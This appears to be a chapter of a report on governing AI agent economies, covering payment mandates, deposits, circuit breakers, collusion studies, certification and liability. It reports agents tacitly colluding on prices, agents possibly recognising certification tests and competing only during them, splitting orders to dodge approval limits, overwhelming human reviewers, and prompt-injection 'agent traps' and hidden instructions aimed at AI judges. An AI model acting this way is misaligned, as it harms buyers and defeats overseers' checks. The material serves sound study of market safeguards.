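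Companies have made some progress towards connecting these schemes. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, September 2026) describes an effort to simplify agent payments across platforms while keeping the safeguards. On 23 November, the payments news site PYMNTS reported that rival AI companies were working together on protocols for agents (*AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation*, 2026). It has also predicted that no single protocol will win (*The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards*, 2026). So as of December 2026, a buyer can't count on every seller to recognise her mandate.

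### Sandbox economies and permeability

A spending cap on each agent doesn't limit what many agents do together. If 10,000 agents each have a $200 cap and respond to the same false rumour, they can spend $2 million within seconds without any of them breaking a rule.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) discusses this larger problem. It uses the term *sandbox economy* for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another, and it classifies these economies by origin and permeability. *Origin* is whether someone builds the economy on purpose or it emerges as people adopt agents for their own reasons. *Permeability* is how much events inside the sandbox can affect the economy outside it, and vice versa.

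A laboratory market in which agents trade play money is intentional and almost impermeable. A market that a company sets up for purchasing agents to bid for real supplies is intentional but permeable. An economy that emerges by accident could also be fairly impermeable, for instance if agents trade tokens that no bank will accept. But Tomašev and colleagues expect an accidental and highly permeable agent economy unless something changes. A fully permeable "sandbox" is no longer separate, because its agents are taking part in the human economy. Agent payments by card or in dollar-linked coins are a step towards full permeability.

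A crisis among agents could spread to the wider economy. Tomašev and colleagues compare this danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices. They suggest, among other measures, giving agents a separate currency and supervising its exchange into ordinary money. This would slow the spread of a crisis but not remove the risk, since that would require sealing the agents' economy off completely, which would make it useless to people outside.

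No single company can choose how permeable the agent economy is. Suppose 100 companies each decide whether to connect their agents directly to their bank accounts. Connecting saves a company $10,000 a year, but it makes a crisis more likely and adds $300 to every company's expected losses, including its own. Each company therefore gains $9,700 by connecting, whatever the others do. But when all 100 connect, each saves $10,000 and expects to lose $30,000, so each is $20,000 worse off than if none had connected. If one company then disconnected, its shortfall would grow to $29,700, because it would give up the $10,000 saving and avoid only $300 of expected losses.

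This is a *collective-action problem* with the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma in the last section. The companies would all accept a rule that kept everyone disconnected, but none has a reason to follow it alone. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that the accidental, permeable outcome is more likely because coordinating is difficult.

### Controls on a whole market

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose controls for a deliberately designed market of agents. Agents would get outside data only through vetted gateways, and a person would check consequential actions, such as payments, before they took effect. Each agent would register for a role, which would determine the tools and databases it could use. For example, the market's software would block an agent registered as a data analyst from running code, whatever its reasons.

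Each agent would also have a permanent cryptographic identity, linked in a central directory to its owner's verified legal identity. The same would apply to agents created by other agents. Otherwise an owner could escape responsibility by having a registered agent launch an unregistered one.

Permanent identities also make a reputation worth protecting. Suppose a trusted agent earns its operator $5 more per sale than a newcomer would, and the operator expects another 100 sales. Cheating a customer would bring in $200 once but lose $500 in future earnings, so it doesn't pay. But if the operator can open a new account and regain full trust after 20 sales, cheating costs only $100 and becomes profitable. Linking both accounts to the legal owner restores the $500 penalty. (*Tempting the Agent* (2026) studies the economics of reputation in agent markets without persistent identities.) Even then,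 the operator can replace the model behind a trusted account, and the old record may be a poor guide to the new model.

A reputation system also has to count something that is expensive to fake. Based on Ling and colleagues' estimate, 1,000 fake sales paid through x402 would cost only about $2.60 in fees. Tomašev and colleagues propose searching for circular payments and quickly excluding agents that breach trust, including by freezing any deposit.

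Finally, they propose *circuit breakers*, automatic measures that slow or stop trading when warning signs appear. Suppose agents in a market normally exchange 1,000 offers a minute. At 5,000, the operator might limit how often the busiest agents can make offers, or raise their transaction fees. At 20,000, it might pause all non-essential activity until someone has identified the cause. Starting with small measures limits the disruption from a false alarm, such as a jump to 5,000 offers when a popular concert goes on sale. But agents that know the threshold might rush to trade just before it is reached, so Tomašev and colleagues would hide the details of the monitoring from them.

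Parts of this scheme exist, but mostly for single purchases or for markets run by people:

| Control | What exists | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Gated channels | Approval before a purchase, as in AP2 | Vetted gateways around a whole agent market |
| Identity | Agent keys in AP2 mandates; registration with card networks | A directory linking every agent to a legal owner |
| Roles | Access rights inside a company's own software | Registered roles that apply across a market |
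| Reputation | Ratings of human sellers and companies | Tamper-resistant records that decide what an agent may do |
| Circuit breakers | Trading halts on stock exchanges | Graduated slowdowns and halts for agent markets |

### Disclosure and rigid protocols

Rules like these might also prevent useful trade. In a simulation published in Harvard Business Review in 2026, AI agents represented the companies on both sides of a deal. The researchers varied how much commercially relevant information the companies disclosed, how much authority their agents had, whether agents could see reputations, and how rigidly a protocol structured the interaction.

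Of the four, only disclosure helped consistently. More authority helped mainly later, when agents had to move from assessing a deal to committing to it. Visible reputations made agents more likely to engage with a company and propose an exploratory meeting. The structured protocol backfired, with fewer exchanges progressing through the early and middle stages.

This evidence is only suggestive. Infobae's Spanish version of the article gives the direction of each effect but not its size or the number of runs. It also focuses on whether exchanges progressed, and a rule that stops bad deals would look harmful by that measure. The result isn't direct evidence against AP2, which controls authorisation and payment but leaves negotiation to other software. The researchers recommend running small pilots with limited permissions and deciding in advance when a person takes over. Many companies may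 need time to prepare, since only 45% of the 55 executives the researchers surveyed thought their company was ready for agents that generate or accept sales leads.

Disclosure can also do harm, depending on what it reveals. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) makes the general point that information can change how agents bargain, so information that helps one agent may not improve the result for all of them.

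Suppose a seller with a cost of $40 per item faces ten buyers. Seven value the item at $60 and three at $90, but the seller can't tell them apart. The best single price is $60, which earns the seller $20 from each buyer, or $200 in total. A price of $90 would earn $50 from each of only three buyers, or $150. At $60, the three buyers who value the item at $90 also gain $30 each, so the seller and buyers together gain $290.

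Now the seller's agent obtains data that marks four buyers as keen, although only two of them are. Charging those four $90 is more profitable, because selling to the two keen buyers at that price makes a profit of $100, compared with $80 from selling to all four at $60. The other six still pay $60. The seller's profit rises from $200 to $220, but the two buyers wrongly marked as keen, who would have bought the item at $60, go without it. The buyers' total gain falls from $90 to $30, and the overall gain falls from $290 to $250.

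Perfectly accurate data would have restored the lost sales, but the seller would then have charged each buyer the full value and taken the entire $290. The companies in the simulation would mostly want to disclose facts that help the other side judge whether a deal is suitable, such as product specifications. A designer can require disclosure of those facts without requiring buyers to reveal their top price.

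### Where the limits break

An attacker can manipulate an agent without making it break its mandate. Tomašev and colleagues describe *agent traps*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or database that an agent will later read. The agent trusts this text and may reveal private data or authorise a fraudulent payment. A mandate for one shoe from one seller leaves little room for this, but one for "running shoes under $200 from any seller" lets the attacker direct the whole $200 to a fake shop.

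The agent also drafts the mandate, so an attacker could influence the draft before the buyer signs it. The AP2 approval screen is meant to guard against this, because no language model controls what it displays. But the buyer still has to read it and notice that the list of sellers is too broad.

Human approval becomes harder as requests multiply. If 1,000 agents each ask for approval 20 times a day, and a careful check takes 30 seconds, the checks take about 167 hours a day, or the full working day of 21 people. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a highly capable system might deliberately overwhelm its human reviewers. If a company requires approval only above $50, an agent can avoid it by splitting a $200 order into four. A limit on total daily spending prevents agents from getting around the limit this way, but it also stops some legitimate purchases late in the day.

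Every gate on agents' actions makes them less useful, because agents are useful because they can affect the outside world. Tomašev and colleagues call this conflict between usefulness and safety the *leakage problem*. They suggest testing different market designs on narrow, easily controlled tasks first.

A spending cap that is too low can be worse than no cap. In the earlier example of an agent buying computing capacity, the best cap was $800. With a cap of $500, the designer's expected loss would be 0.056, compared to 0.040 without a cap, because the agent would buy too little whenever the task needs more than $500.

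## Charges, deposits and penalties

A spending cap blocks every purchase above it, including those worth making. A charge is more selective, because an agent can still go ahead when its principal gains more than the charge. Charges therefore suit an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Suppose an action costs bystanders $5. With a $5 charge, an agent whose principal would gain $3 gives the action up, and one whose principal would gain $8 goes ahead and pays. Both choices are right if we count everyone's gains and losses. Economists call this kind of charge a Pigouvian tax. (As before, this works only if the agent or its deployer weighs costs.)

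### Fees for clutter and for messages

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues suggest such a charge for a database that many agents write to and search. An agent that fills it with near-duplicates makes everyone else's searches less accurate and more expensive. Suppose an agent saves 2 cents by storing a summary without checking whether the database already has one, and the extra entry costs each of 1,000 other agents a hundredth of a cent. The others lose 10 cents in total, but the first agent has no incentive to prevent that loss.

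Under the proposal, software would compare the meaning of each new entry with that of the verified ones and charge a fee that rises with the overlap. New, verifiable information would cost little. If the fee were 10 cents times the overlap, an entry that is 95% redundant would cost 9.5 cents, so the agent would do better to check the verified entries first.

Overlap is an imperfect measure of harm, though. If a second laboratory confirms a drug's side effect, its report is useful because it closely matches the first. Tomašev and colleagues concede that redundancy is sometimes desirable and that each problem would need its own estimate of what information is worth. A fee based only on overlap would also be lowest for invented facts, which match nothing in the database, so somebody still has to verify the entries.

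They also consider a tiny tax on each message between agents. Without the tax, messages cost almost nothing, so an agent can wear down a seller with repeated offers or probe other agents for weaknesses. At a tenth of a cent per message, an agent that sends a million offers pays $1,000, while one that closes a deal in 20 messages pays 2 cents.

But the x402 payments that Jin and colleagues counted averaged about five cents, so a 2-cent tax would equal about 40% of the average payment. An attacker who expects to steal $5,000 with a million messages would still profit after paying the $1,000 tax. A free daily allowance would spare small traders, but it would also reward anyone who opens many accounts.

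### How large a deposit must be

A charge works best when software can measure the harm each time it occurs. Fraud and negligence are harder to detect, so a designer may prefer a deposit, like the one in the computing-slot auction. Tomašev and colleagues propose deposits for high-consequence tasks. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit goes to the injured party or to an insurance pool, without anyone having to track down the deployer.

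Let D be the deposit and g the gain from cheating. A judge catches cheating with probability p and wrongly punishes honest work with probability q. Leaving out the agent's ordinary fee, which it earns either way, the expected payoffs are

cheating: g − pD

honest work: −qD

Honest work is at least as good when −qD ≥ g − pD, which means

D ≥ g / (p − q)

Suppose an agent gains $200 by cheating, and the judge catches 20% of cheats and wrongly punishes 2% of honest agents. To deter cheating, the deposit must be at least $200/(0.20 − 0.02), or about $1,111. An honest agent then loses its deposit on about one task in 50, an average loss of about $22 a task.

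This excludes honest agents that earn less than $22 a task and operators without much cash, since an agent working on 50 tasks at once needs about $55,600 in deposits. A large company can put up that much and absorb an occasional wrongful penalty, but a small firm might not survive the first one. *Tempting the Agent* identifies the same conflict in a model of agents that can abandon a damaged reputation. Larger deposits there discourage cheating but can make honest work more expensive, which also affects how much effort honest agents put in.

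A designer can return the $22. If every agent is honest, forfeited deposits average $22 a task, so sharing them equally across all tasks covers the agents' losses without a subsidy. An agent that cheats would receive the same $22, so the refund doesn't change the incentive to be honest. But each agent still needs $1,111 for the deposit before it starts.

### How accurate the judge must be

The deposit depends on the difference between p and q. The honest agent's average loss is qD, which equals g/(p/q − 1), so it depends on their ratio. With a gain of $200 from cheating, the formulas give:

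| Cheats caught | Honest agents punished | Minimum deposit | Average loss to an honest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | $256 | $5 |
| 20% | 2% | $1,111 | $22 |
| 20% | 10% | $2,000 | $200 |
| 20% | 20% | None is enough | – |

In the third case, an honest agent loses as much on average as a cheat would gain if nobody were watching. In the fourth, the judge does no better than picking agents at random, and a larger deposit only increases the losses of both honest agents and cheats.

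*Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) gives comparable figures for sensors that report soil data, using a test that wrongly rejects 5% of honest reports. The test detects a small manipulation 7.7% of the time, so the deposit must be 36.8 times the gain. For a much larger manipulation, the detection rate rises to 29.4% and the required deposit falls to 4.1 times the gain. When the sensors are all of one type, the test catches manipulation no more often than it rejects honest reports, so no deposit is large enough. An AI judge might have a similar problem if it is a copy of the agent it judges and shares its blind spots.

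Estimates of AI judges' accuracy are still mostly assumptions. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for governing an economy of agents, assumes that agents checking each other's work against a standard rubric catch between 33% and 67% of violations. If they also wrongly punished 2% of honest work, the deposit in the $200 example would be between $308 and $645. The judges decide by majority vote, so these rates no longer hold if colluding agents form the majority.

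A judge is more reliable when it can redo the work. *TAO* (2025) describes a system in which companies that run neural networks for others lodge deposits, and a checker can repeat their calculations. If checks rarely miss fraud, the probability of catching it is roughly the share of results checked, which the designer can raise by paying for more checks. Anyone who challenges a result must also lodge a deposit. This makes groundless accusations costly, which matters if the accuser stands to receive the company's deposit when it is forfeited.

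Most tasks people would like to delegate, such as negotiating a contract, have no single correct answer to recompute, so the judge has to read the agent's work. The agent can hide instructions in that work telling the judge to approve it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want independent bodies to supply AI judges and test them strictly. A judge's average accuracy can still be misleading, because the agents most willing to cheat are also the most likely to try to manipulate the judge.

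Honest judges make mistakes, and they may leave if the penalties are too heavy. *TRUST* (2025), a scheme for auditing the reasoning of language models, sets pay so that honest human auditors make money on average despite their errors. An auditor who earns $2 for each correct vote, loses $10 for each wrong one and errs 10% of the time makes an average of 80 cents a vote. At an error rate of 20%, she loses an average of 40 cents a vote.

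### Collusion between pricing agents

Collusion is hard to penalise because each agent's conduct can look innocent. Two shops may both charge high prices without communicating, which economists call *tacit collusion*. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) notes that competition law targets agreements between people and may not cover tacit collusion.

The pricing algorithms mentioned earlier, which settled on high prices independently, include those of Calvano and colleagues (2020). Their programs used Q-learning, learning by trial and error how profitable each price was likely to be. The programs needed long training, though, and a rival might have been able to exploit them. There is also evidence from outside the laboratory. Algorithmic pricing reached German petrol stations in 2017, and Assad and colleagues found that it raised margins only when all the local competitors adopted it (cited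 in Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*).

Language models removed the need for long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing sellers over 300 periods. In each period, an agent saw past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The researchers told the agents to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation, but the agents still priced above the competitive level. They charged more when warned against undermining profitability than when told that undercutting a rival usually increases sales.

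High prices can last in this market because a seller that undercuts its rival can lose more later than it gains at first. Each unit costs $1 to make. Each seller earns $22.30 a period at the competitive price of $1.473 and $33.75 at the joint monopoly price of $1.925. If one seller cuts its price from $1.925 to about $1.66, it earns about $41 in that period, while its rival earns about $20. But if the rival responds by returning to the competitive price for good, the first seller gains about $7 once and then loses about $11 every period, compared with keeping its price at $1.925.

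High prices don't prove that the agents reason this way. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* points out that collusion depends on how a seller would respond to undercutting, which prices alone can't show. Fish and colleagues partly tested this by rewinding finished runs, replacing an agent's notes with worries about a price war, and running the market again from that point. Prices rose, so this kind of reasoning seems to affect what agents charge, though customers pay too much whatever the explanation.

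The deposit formula also applies to collusion. Colluding at the monopoly price earns each seller an extra $11.45 a period. If a regulator detects collusion 20% of the time and never punishes honest sellers, the penalty must be at least $57.25 for each period of collusion to deter it. If the regulator also wrongly punishes honest sellers 2% of the time, the minimum penalty rises to about $64.

### Instructions or sanctions

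The simplest remedy is to tell agents not to collude. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compares this with enforced fines in a market where two sellers each choose how much of two goods to produce. The sellers can collude by dividing the market between them. In the earlier experiment that the paper set out to replicate, the price of each good was 100 minus half the total quantity, and each seller could make one good for 40 and the other for 50. If the sellers compete, together they produce about 73 units of each good, and the price is about 63. If each produces only its cheaper good, the quantity of each good falls to 60, the price rises to 70, and each seller's profit rises from about 1,444 to 1,800 a round.

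The researchers used three models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash), each paired with itself and with the others. They ran 90 markets without rules, 90 with a prompt that banned collusion, and 90 with sanctions. In the markets with sanctions, ordinary software monitored quantities for signs that sellers had divided the market. It first issued a warning, then took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profits, with a minimum of $200, and as a last step could suspend the seller. Sellers that resumed competing could regain good standing.

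On a scale from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe), collusion averaged 3.10 without rules, 3.02 with the ban and 1.82 with sanctions. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the markets without rules, 44% of those with the ban and 6% of those with sanctions. The sanctions reduced collusion in all six pairings. The ban had mixed effects, and the pair of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it (3.60) than without it (2.93).

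This is a large effect, but the experiment favours the sanctions in two ways. The software imposed fines partly for concentration and specialisation, the same measures that make up the collusion score, so sellers could have learned to keep those measures low rather than to compete. Sellers under sanctions also received a status notice every round, so some of the improvement may have come from the reminders rather than the fines. The software also had to fine sellers often, issuing 427 fines across the 90 markets.

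Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, measured the effect on prices. He ran the market of Fish and colleagues with DeepSeek-V3.1 and the prompt that had encouraged higher prices. One version added a warning that someone was monitoring the market. Another deducted a penalty from profits, equal to a detection probability times the seller's accumulated overcharges. The warning removed about 58% of the average excess over the competitive price, and the penalty removed about 86%. The agents never saw the penalty formula, and their notes gave no clear sign that they had noticed the penalty. They seem to have responded only to lower profits.

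The form of a penalty matters as well as its size. Garra based his penalty on a model by the economist Joseph Harrington. In that model, a fixed fine does not change the price a cartel eventually settles on, because the fine is the same however large the overcharge, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower that price.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes a third, less encouraging experiment in the same kind of market, using a small DeepSeek-R1 model. Telling the agents to avoid collusion raised the average price from $1.669 to $1.900 and lowered profits, so customers and sellers both did worse. When the same model acted as a "warden" and set fines, the price fell only to $1.641, a change well within the margin of error.

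| Experiment and measure | No rule | Instruction or warning | Penalties | Competitive level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 | 0 |
| Garra, price | $1.730 | $1.582 | $1.508 | $1.473 |
| *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, price | $1.669 | $1.900 | $1.641 | $1.473 |

The difference most likely comes from how violations were identified and fined. In the first two experiments, a fixed formula identified violations, using benchmarks calculated from the market's known costs and demand. In the third, a small language model decided whom to fine and by how much, and its fines came to only a few per cent of profits. A regulator of a real market would have less reliable benchmarks than the formula had, because nobody knows the true demand, so the competitive price is uncertain. If two shops raise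 their prices by 10% in the same week, they may be colluding, or their supplier may have raised its prices.

Reading the agents' reasoning doesn't solve this problem. In the third experiment, adjusting the model's internal calculations to make it more or less collusive moved profits between almost the competitive level and 78% of the way to monopoly. But a model that read the agents' written reasoning put the chance of collusion at 32% to 34% throughout, and a panel of seven models did no better at spotting the change. For a judge like this, p is about equal to q, so no deposit would be large enough.

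Instructions may work better on more capable models. The same researchers report that GPT-5.4 responded better to prompts against collusion, and Keppo and colleagues found that such prompts also affected GPT-5-mini. Adding an instruction takes almost no effort, so a deployer has little reason to leave it out. But a regulator can't rely on it, because the deployer writes the prompt and profits from high prices.

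Changing who competes is another option. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, two agents told to value long-run profits priced 22% above the competitive level. The excess fell to 10% when one agent pursued only short-run profits, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival's past prices. With three sellers the excess was 36%, but with five it was 3%. Using models of different sizes made almost no difference (21%), because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues likewise found that mixing models from different companies did not reliably prevent collusion. Requiring competitors to use different models might therefore achieve little, while limits on sharing price data look more promising.

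Human cartels also break up when a member confesses. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists leniency for confessing members and rewards for whistleblowers among the tools designers might adapt. Both raise the chance of detection without a better judge. They are harder to apply to tacit collusion, where the agents may have no agreement to report.

### Safety checks and cheaper rivals

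Penalties discourage bad conduct by agents already in the market, but competition also influences which agents enter it. Safety checks take computing power and time, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents that skip them could undercut safer ones. This would be adverse selection, because customers can't see which agents have been careful.

Suppose a task costs $10 to do without checks and $12 with them. An unchecked agent causes its customer a $200 loss on 5% of tasks, and a checked agent does so on 1%. Including these losses, the unchecked agent costs $20 a task and the checked one $14. But if customers can't tell them apart, an unchecked agent can charge $11 and take all the business. Customers who know about the risk can't solve the problem by offering less for every agent, because the checked agents have higher costs and would leave first.

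Tomašev and colleagues propose safety certificates that let checked agents charge more. In this example, a customer would pay up to $8 extra for a certified agent, because the expected loss falls from $10 to $2. The checks cost $2, so the certificate is worthwhile if it adds less than $6 a task in other costs.

This depends on an accurate certifier. If 30% of certified agents were unchecked, the average loss with a certified agent would be $4.40, and customers would pay only $5.60 extra. An operator that dropped its checks after certification would save $2 a task and keep charging the higher price. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to be recertified periodically, which would limit this. They concede that the costs and risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance, so the right premium may be hard to determine.

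A voluntary certificate works only if the customer bears the harm. A pricing agent's customer is a shop, which profits from collusion. In the market described above, a shop would pay up to $11.45 a period more for an agent that could sustain the monopoly price, so a certificate of competitive behaviour would make the agent less valuable to the shop.

For this reason, *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that such agents should have to be certified before they make market decisions. One objection is that firms may lawfully watch each other's prices and respond, so the rule would hold software to a stricter standard than people. The paper replies that the law tolerates tacit collusion because people find it hard to sustain, a reason that disappears if software can sustain it easily. This reply is persuasive for markets with two similar sellers,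 but evidence from Keppo and colleagues suggests it is weaker for markets with many.

The proposed tests would measure the prices and profits an agent achieves against many different opponents, not the explanations it gives. The certifier would keep the tests off the public internet and refresh them often. A certificate would cover one prompt template, and changing the template or retraining the model would void it.

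An agent might still recognise the test and compete only while it lasts, as Volkswagen's diesel cars cut their emissions during tests. The paper suggests looking for signs of this in the model's internal calculations, since its written reasoning may not reveal them. It also reports that adjusting those calculations lowered the average price to $1.494, close to the competitive level. But the opposite adjustment produced the strongest collusion in the study, so a certifier would have to make sure deployers couldn't easily undo the original one.

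The scope of a certificate affects who can afford one. If each certificate covered a single product, region and prompt, a retailer with 50 products, four regions and two prompts would need 400. A certificate for the whole model would be much cheaper but would give less assurance about how the agent behaves in any particular market.

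## Legal liability and insurance

Like fines, deposits and certificates, ordinary law works through the people behind an agent. An agent owns nothing and nobody can sue it, so when it causes a loss, the law must determine which person or company pays. That liability also gives them a reason to prevent further losses.

Suppose the agent that misread a decimal point and ordered 1,000 chairs instead of 100 was acting for a woman planning a wedding. The chairs cost $20 each, so the seller charges her debit card $20,000 instead of $2,000. A payment mandate with a $2,500 limit would have blocked the order, but she never set one. In the EU she could usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days, but if she notices the mistake too late, someone has to bear the extra $18,000.

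### Following one loss through the chain

She might first tell the seller that she never agreed to buy 1,000 chairs. In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that binds nobody until a country enacts it. Under the Model Law, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it (UNCITRAL, 2025). Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, an automated system's action counts as the action of whoever uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. Under these rules, the order for the chairs counts as hers.

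Under an optional article, the seller cannot rely on the order if the buyer could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it. If the order mentioned 100 guests, the seller should have noticed the mistake, but a furniture wholesaler that saw only a large order may have had no reason to doubt it. The first condition could also become harder to meet, since a buyer who knows that agents often misread quantities might reasonably have expected a mistake.

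It is unclear what a seller "knows" when its agent took the order. UNCITRAL considered a rule on this but left the matter to judges. Companies that trade frequently can settle such points by contract, and *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains terms drafted for them.

She could also dispute the payment with her bank. In the United States, Regulation E limits what consumers lose to unauthorised electronic transfers. But a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if it was made by someone to whom the consumer gave the means of access, such as a card and its code, unless the consumer had told the bank that this person could no longer use it. The agent's payment therefore probably wouldn't count as unauthorised, whether the agent is treated like a person to whom she lent her card or as a tool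 she used to pay. Tech Times reported in May 2026 that the rule does not address agents that depart from their instructions, and that neither the Federal Trade Commission nor any state regulator had proposed rules on liability for agents' purchases. It added that a buyer who pays in dollar-linked coins through x402 has no card issuer to complain to.

That leaves the deployer that supplied the agent and the developer of the model inside it. The deployer's terms of service may disclaim responsibility for purchases. The developer has no contract with her, and courts in many countries are reluctant to compensate strangers for purely financial losses caused by negligence. So unless the seller should have spotted the mistake, she will probably bear most of the loss.

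The companies can't simply blame the software, however. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own misstatements, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Even under these rules, a claimant has to show why a particular company should pay.

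### Product liability for software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes software a product, so its manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it was not careless. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, as corrected by the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853*. A company that sells an agent under its own name counts as the manufacturer. The model's developer is also liable if a defect in the model made the agent defective. An injured person can then claim the whole amount from either company, and terms of service can't remove that right.

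The directive does not cover the unwanted chairs, because they are a purely financial loss. It compensates individuals only for death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data they don't use for work. She could claim if the agent had deleted her family photographs, but a company that lost its accounts the same way could not.

Claimants have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is difficult when the evidence is inside a company's software. The directive therefore shifts some of the burden. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company does not, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions.

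A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a great deal for models whose behaviour surprises their developers. But the company can't escape liability by showing that the defect arose later if the cause was a software update under its control or the lack of a necessary safety update.

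### What agency law offers

Agency law is the set of rules that courts have developed over centuries for people who act on behalf of others. Only people and organisations can be agents under this law, so Kolt uses it as a guide for designers and legislators, without claiming that it already governs AI agents.

A human assistant asked to buy 1,000 chairs for a garden wedding would probably check that the number was right. Under agency law, an agent must interpret instructions as the principal would reasonably have meant them, and must sometimes ask for clarification. Kolt discusses training AI agents to be uncertain about what their principals want so that they ask more often, but each question takes up some of the time the principal hoped to save.

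Human agents also owe their principals loyalty. They may not profit from the principal's transactions, help the other side, or use her confidential information for anyone else. An AI agent with no interests of its own may still act disloyally, because its developer may earn more when it favours certain sellers, or may also run the seller's agent. One remedy is to presume disloyalty until someone explains how the agent's actions served the user.

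The duty of disclosure is harder to apply to AI agents. A human agent must tell his principal facts that he knows, or should know, the principal would want. But researchers can't yet reliably establish what a model knows, so it is unclear when the model has withheld something.

A human agent may appoint a sub-agent only if he reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when he cannot reach her. An AI agent's mandate could include a similar limit, but this would not settle whether the sub-agent must report only to the agent that appointed it or also to the human principal, who may know the least about what the sub-agent is doing.

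The analogy fails mainly when someone breaks these rules. A disloyal broker can lose his licence, savings and reputation, which an AI agent may not have or value. Agency law also ties a principal's liability partly to her control over the agent. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that operators could therefore avoid liability by controlling their AI agents less.

Kolt would instead allocate liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. For the chairs, that suggests holding the deployer liable, since it could have made the agent confirm unusual quantities. Agency law holds human specialists to a higher standard of care. Kolt is more cautious about doing the same for specialised agents, because large developers might then avoid building them and leave the work to smaller companies with less money for safety.

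### When liability deters

Suppose the confirmation step costs the deployer $1 per order in lost sales and staff time. It lowers the chance of an $18,000 mistake from 1 in 5,000 orders to 1 in 50,000, so the expected loss falls from $3.60 to $0.36 an order. The step is clearly worth having, and a deployer that pays for every mistake will add it. In general, a deployer that cares only about its own costs takes a precaution if

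c < (p₀ − p₁) × s × min(L, A)

c is the cost of the precaution, p₀ is the chance of a mistake without it, and p₁ is the chance with it. L is the loss, A is the most the deployer can pay, and s is the share of victims who can prove their claims.

If only a quarter of victims can prove their claims, the step saves the deployer $0.81 an order, which is less than the $1 it costs. If every victim can prove a claim but the deployer has only $4,000, the saving is $0.72. In both cases the deployer leaves the step out. Courts could correct the first problem by awarding four times the loss, but a deployer with $4,000 can't pay $72,000. A large company could also limit what it has to pay by running its agents through a subsidiary with few assets.

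Compulsory insurance, like that for drivers in most countries, addresses the deployer's shortage of money. If the deployer must buy cover for the full $18,000, its premium will be about $3.60 an order without the confirmation step and $0.36 with it, plus the insurer's own costs. Spending $1 on the confirmation step then saves the deployer $3.24, even though it has only $4,000. The victim gets paid even if the deployer goes bankrupt. A deposit could achieve the same, but the deployer would have to find $18,000 in advance.

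But the premium has to vary with the risk. Suppose half of all deployers use the step and the insurer charges everyone the average, $1.98 an order. Adding the step then saves a deployer almost nothing. The insurer could make the deployer pay the first part of each claim, but that part would have to be at least $5,556 to justify the step, and this deployer has only $4,000. Insurance doesn't solve the problem of proof either. The insurer doesn't pay victims who can't prove their claims, so if three quarters of them can't, the difference in premiums shrinks to $0.81.

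Risk-based premiums also require data that insurers mostly lack. In this example, a deployer without the confirmation step has about a 14% chance of getting through 10,000 orders without a mistake, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence of a low mistake rate. An insurer would need about 150,000 orders without a mistake to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 50,000, and by then the deployer may have replaced the model. Such records are hard to collect because agents make so few genuine purchases. Besides claims, insurers would need the number of orders, the model version behind each one, and the mistakes that nobody claimed for.

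Insurers would also need to know which customers use the same model. Across a million orders a year, the deployers without the confirmation step would make about 200 of these mistakes. If they shared a model and a faulty update spoiled one order in ten for a day, the update would cause about 274 mistakes that day. An insurer that had set its reserves on the assumption that mistakes were independent could run out of money. Some insurers have chosen to avoid such risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover.

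### Licences that bad models can't profit from

A regulator could also screen models before anyone suffers a loss. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) treats regulation as a mechanism that the regulator designs and in which model providers have private information about how their models behave. The regulator can only test a model from outside on a limited sample, so a bad model may pass by luck.

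In one proposed scheme, the provider pays an entry fee and receives a licence that limits its earnings according to test results. The scheme is meant to keep out providers of non-compliant models, who would expect to lose money, while providers of compliant models would expect a profit and enter.

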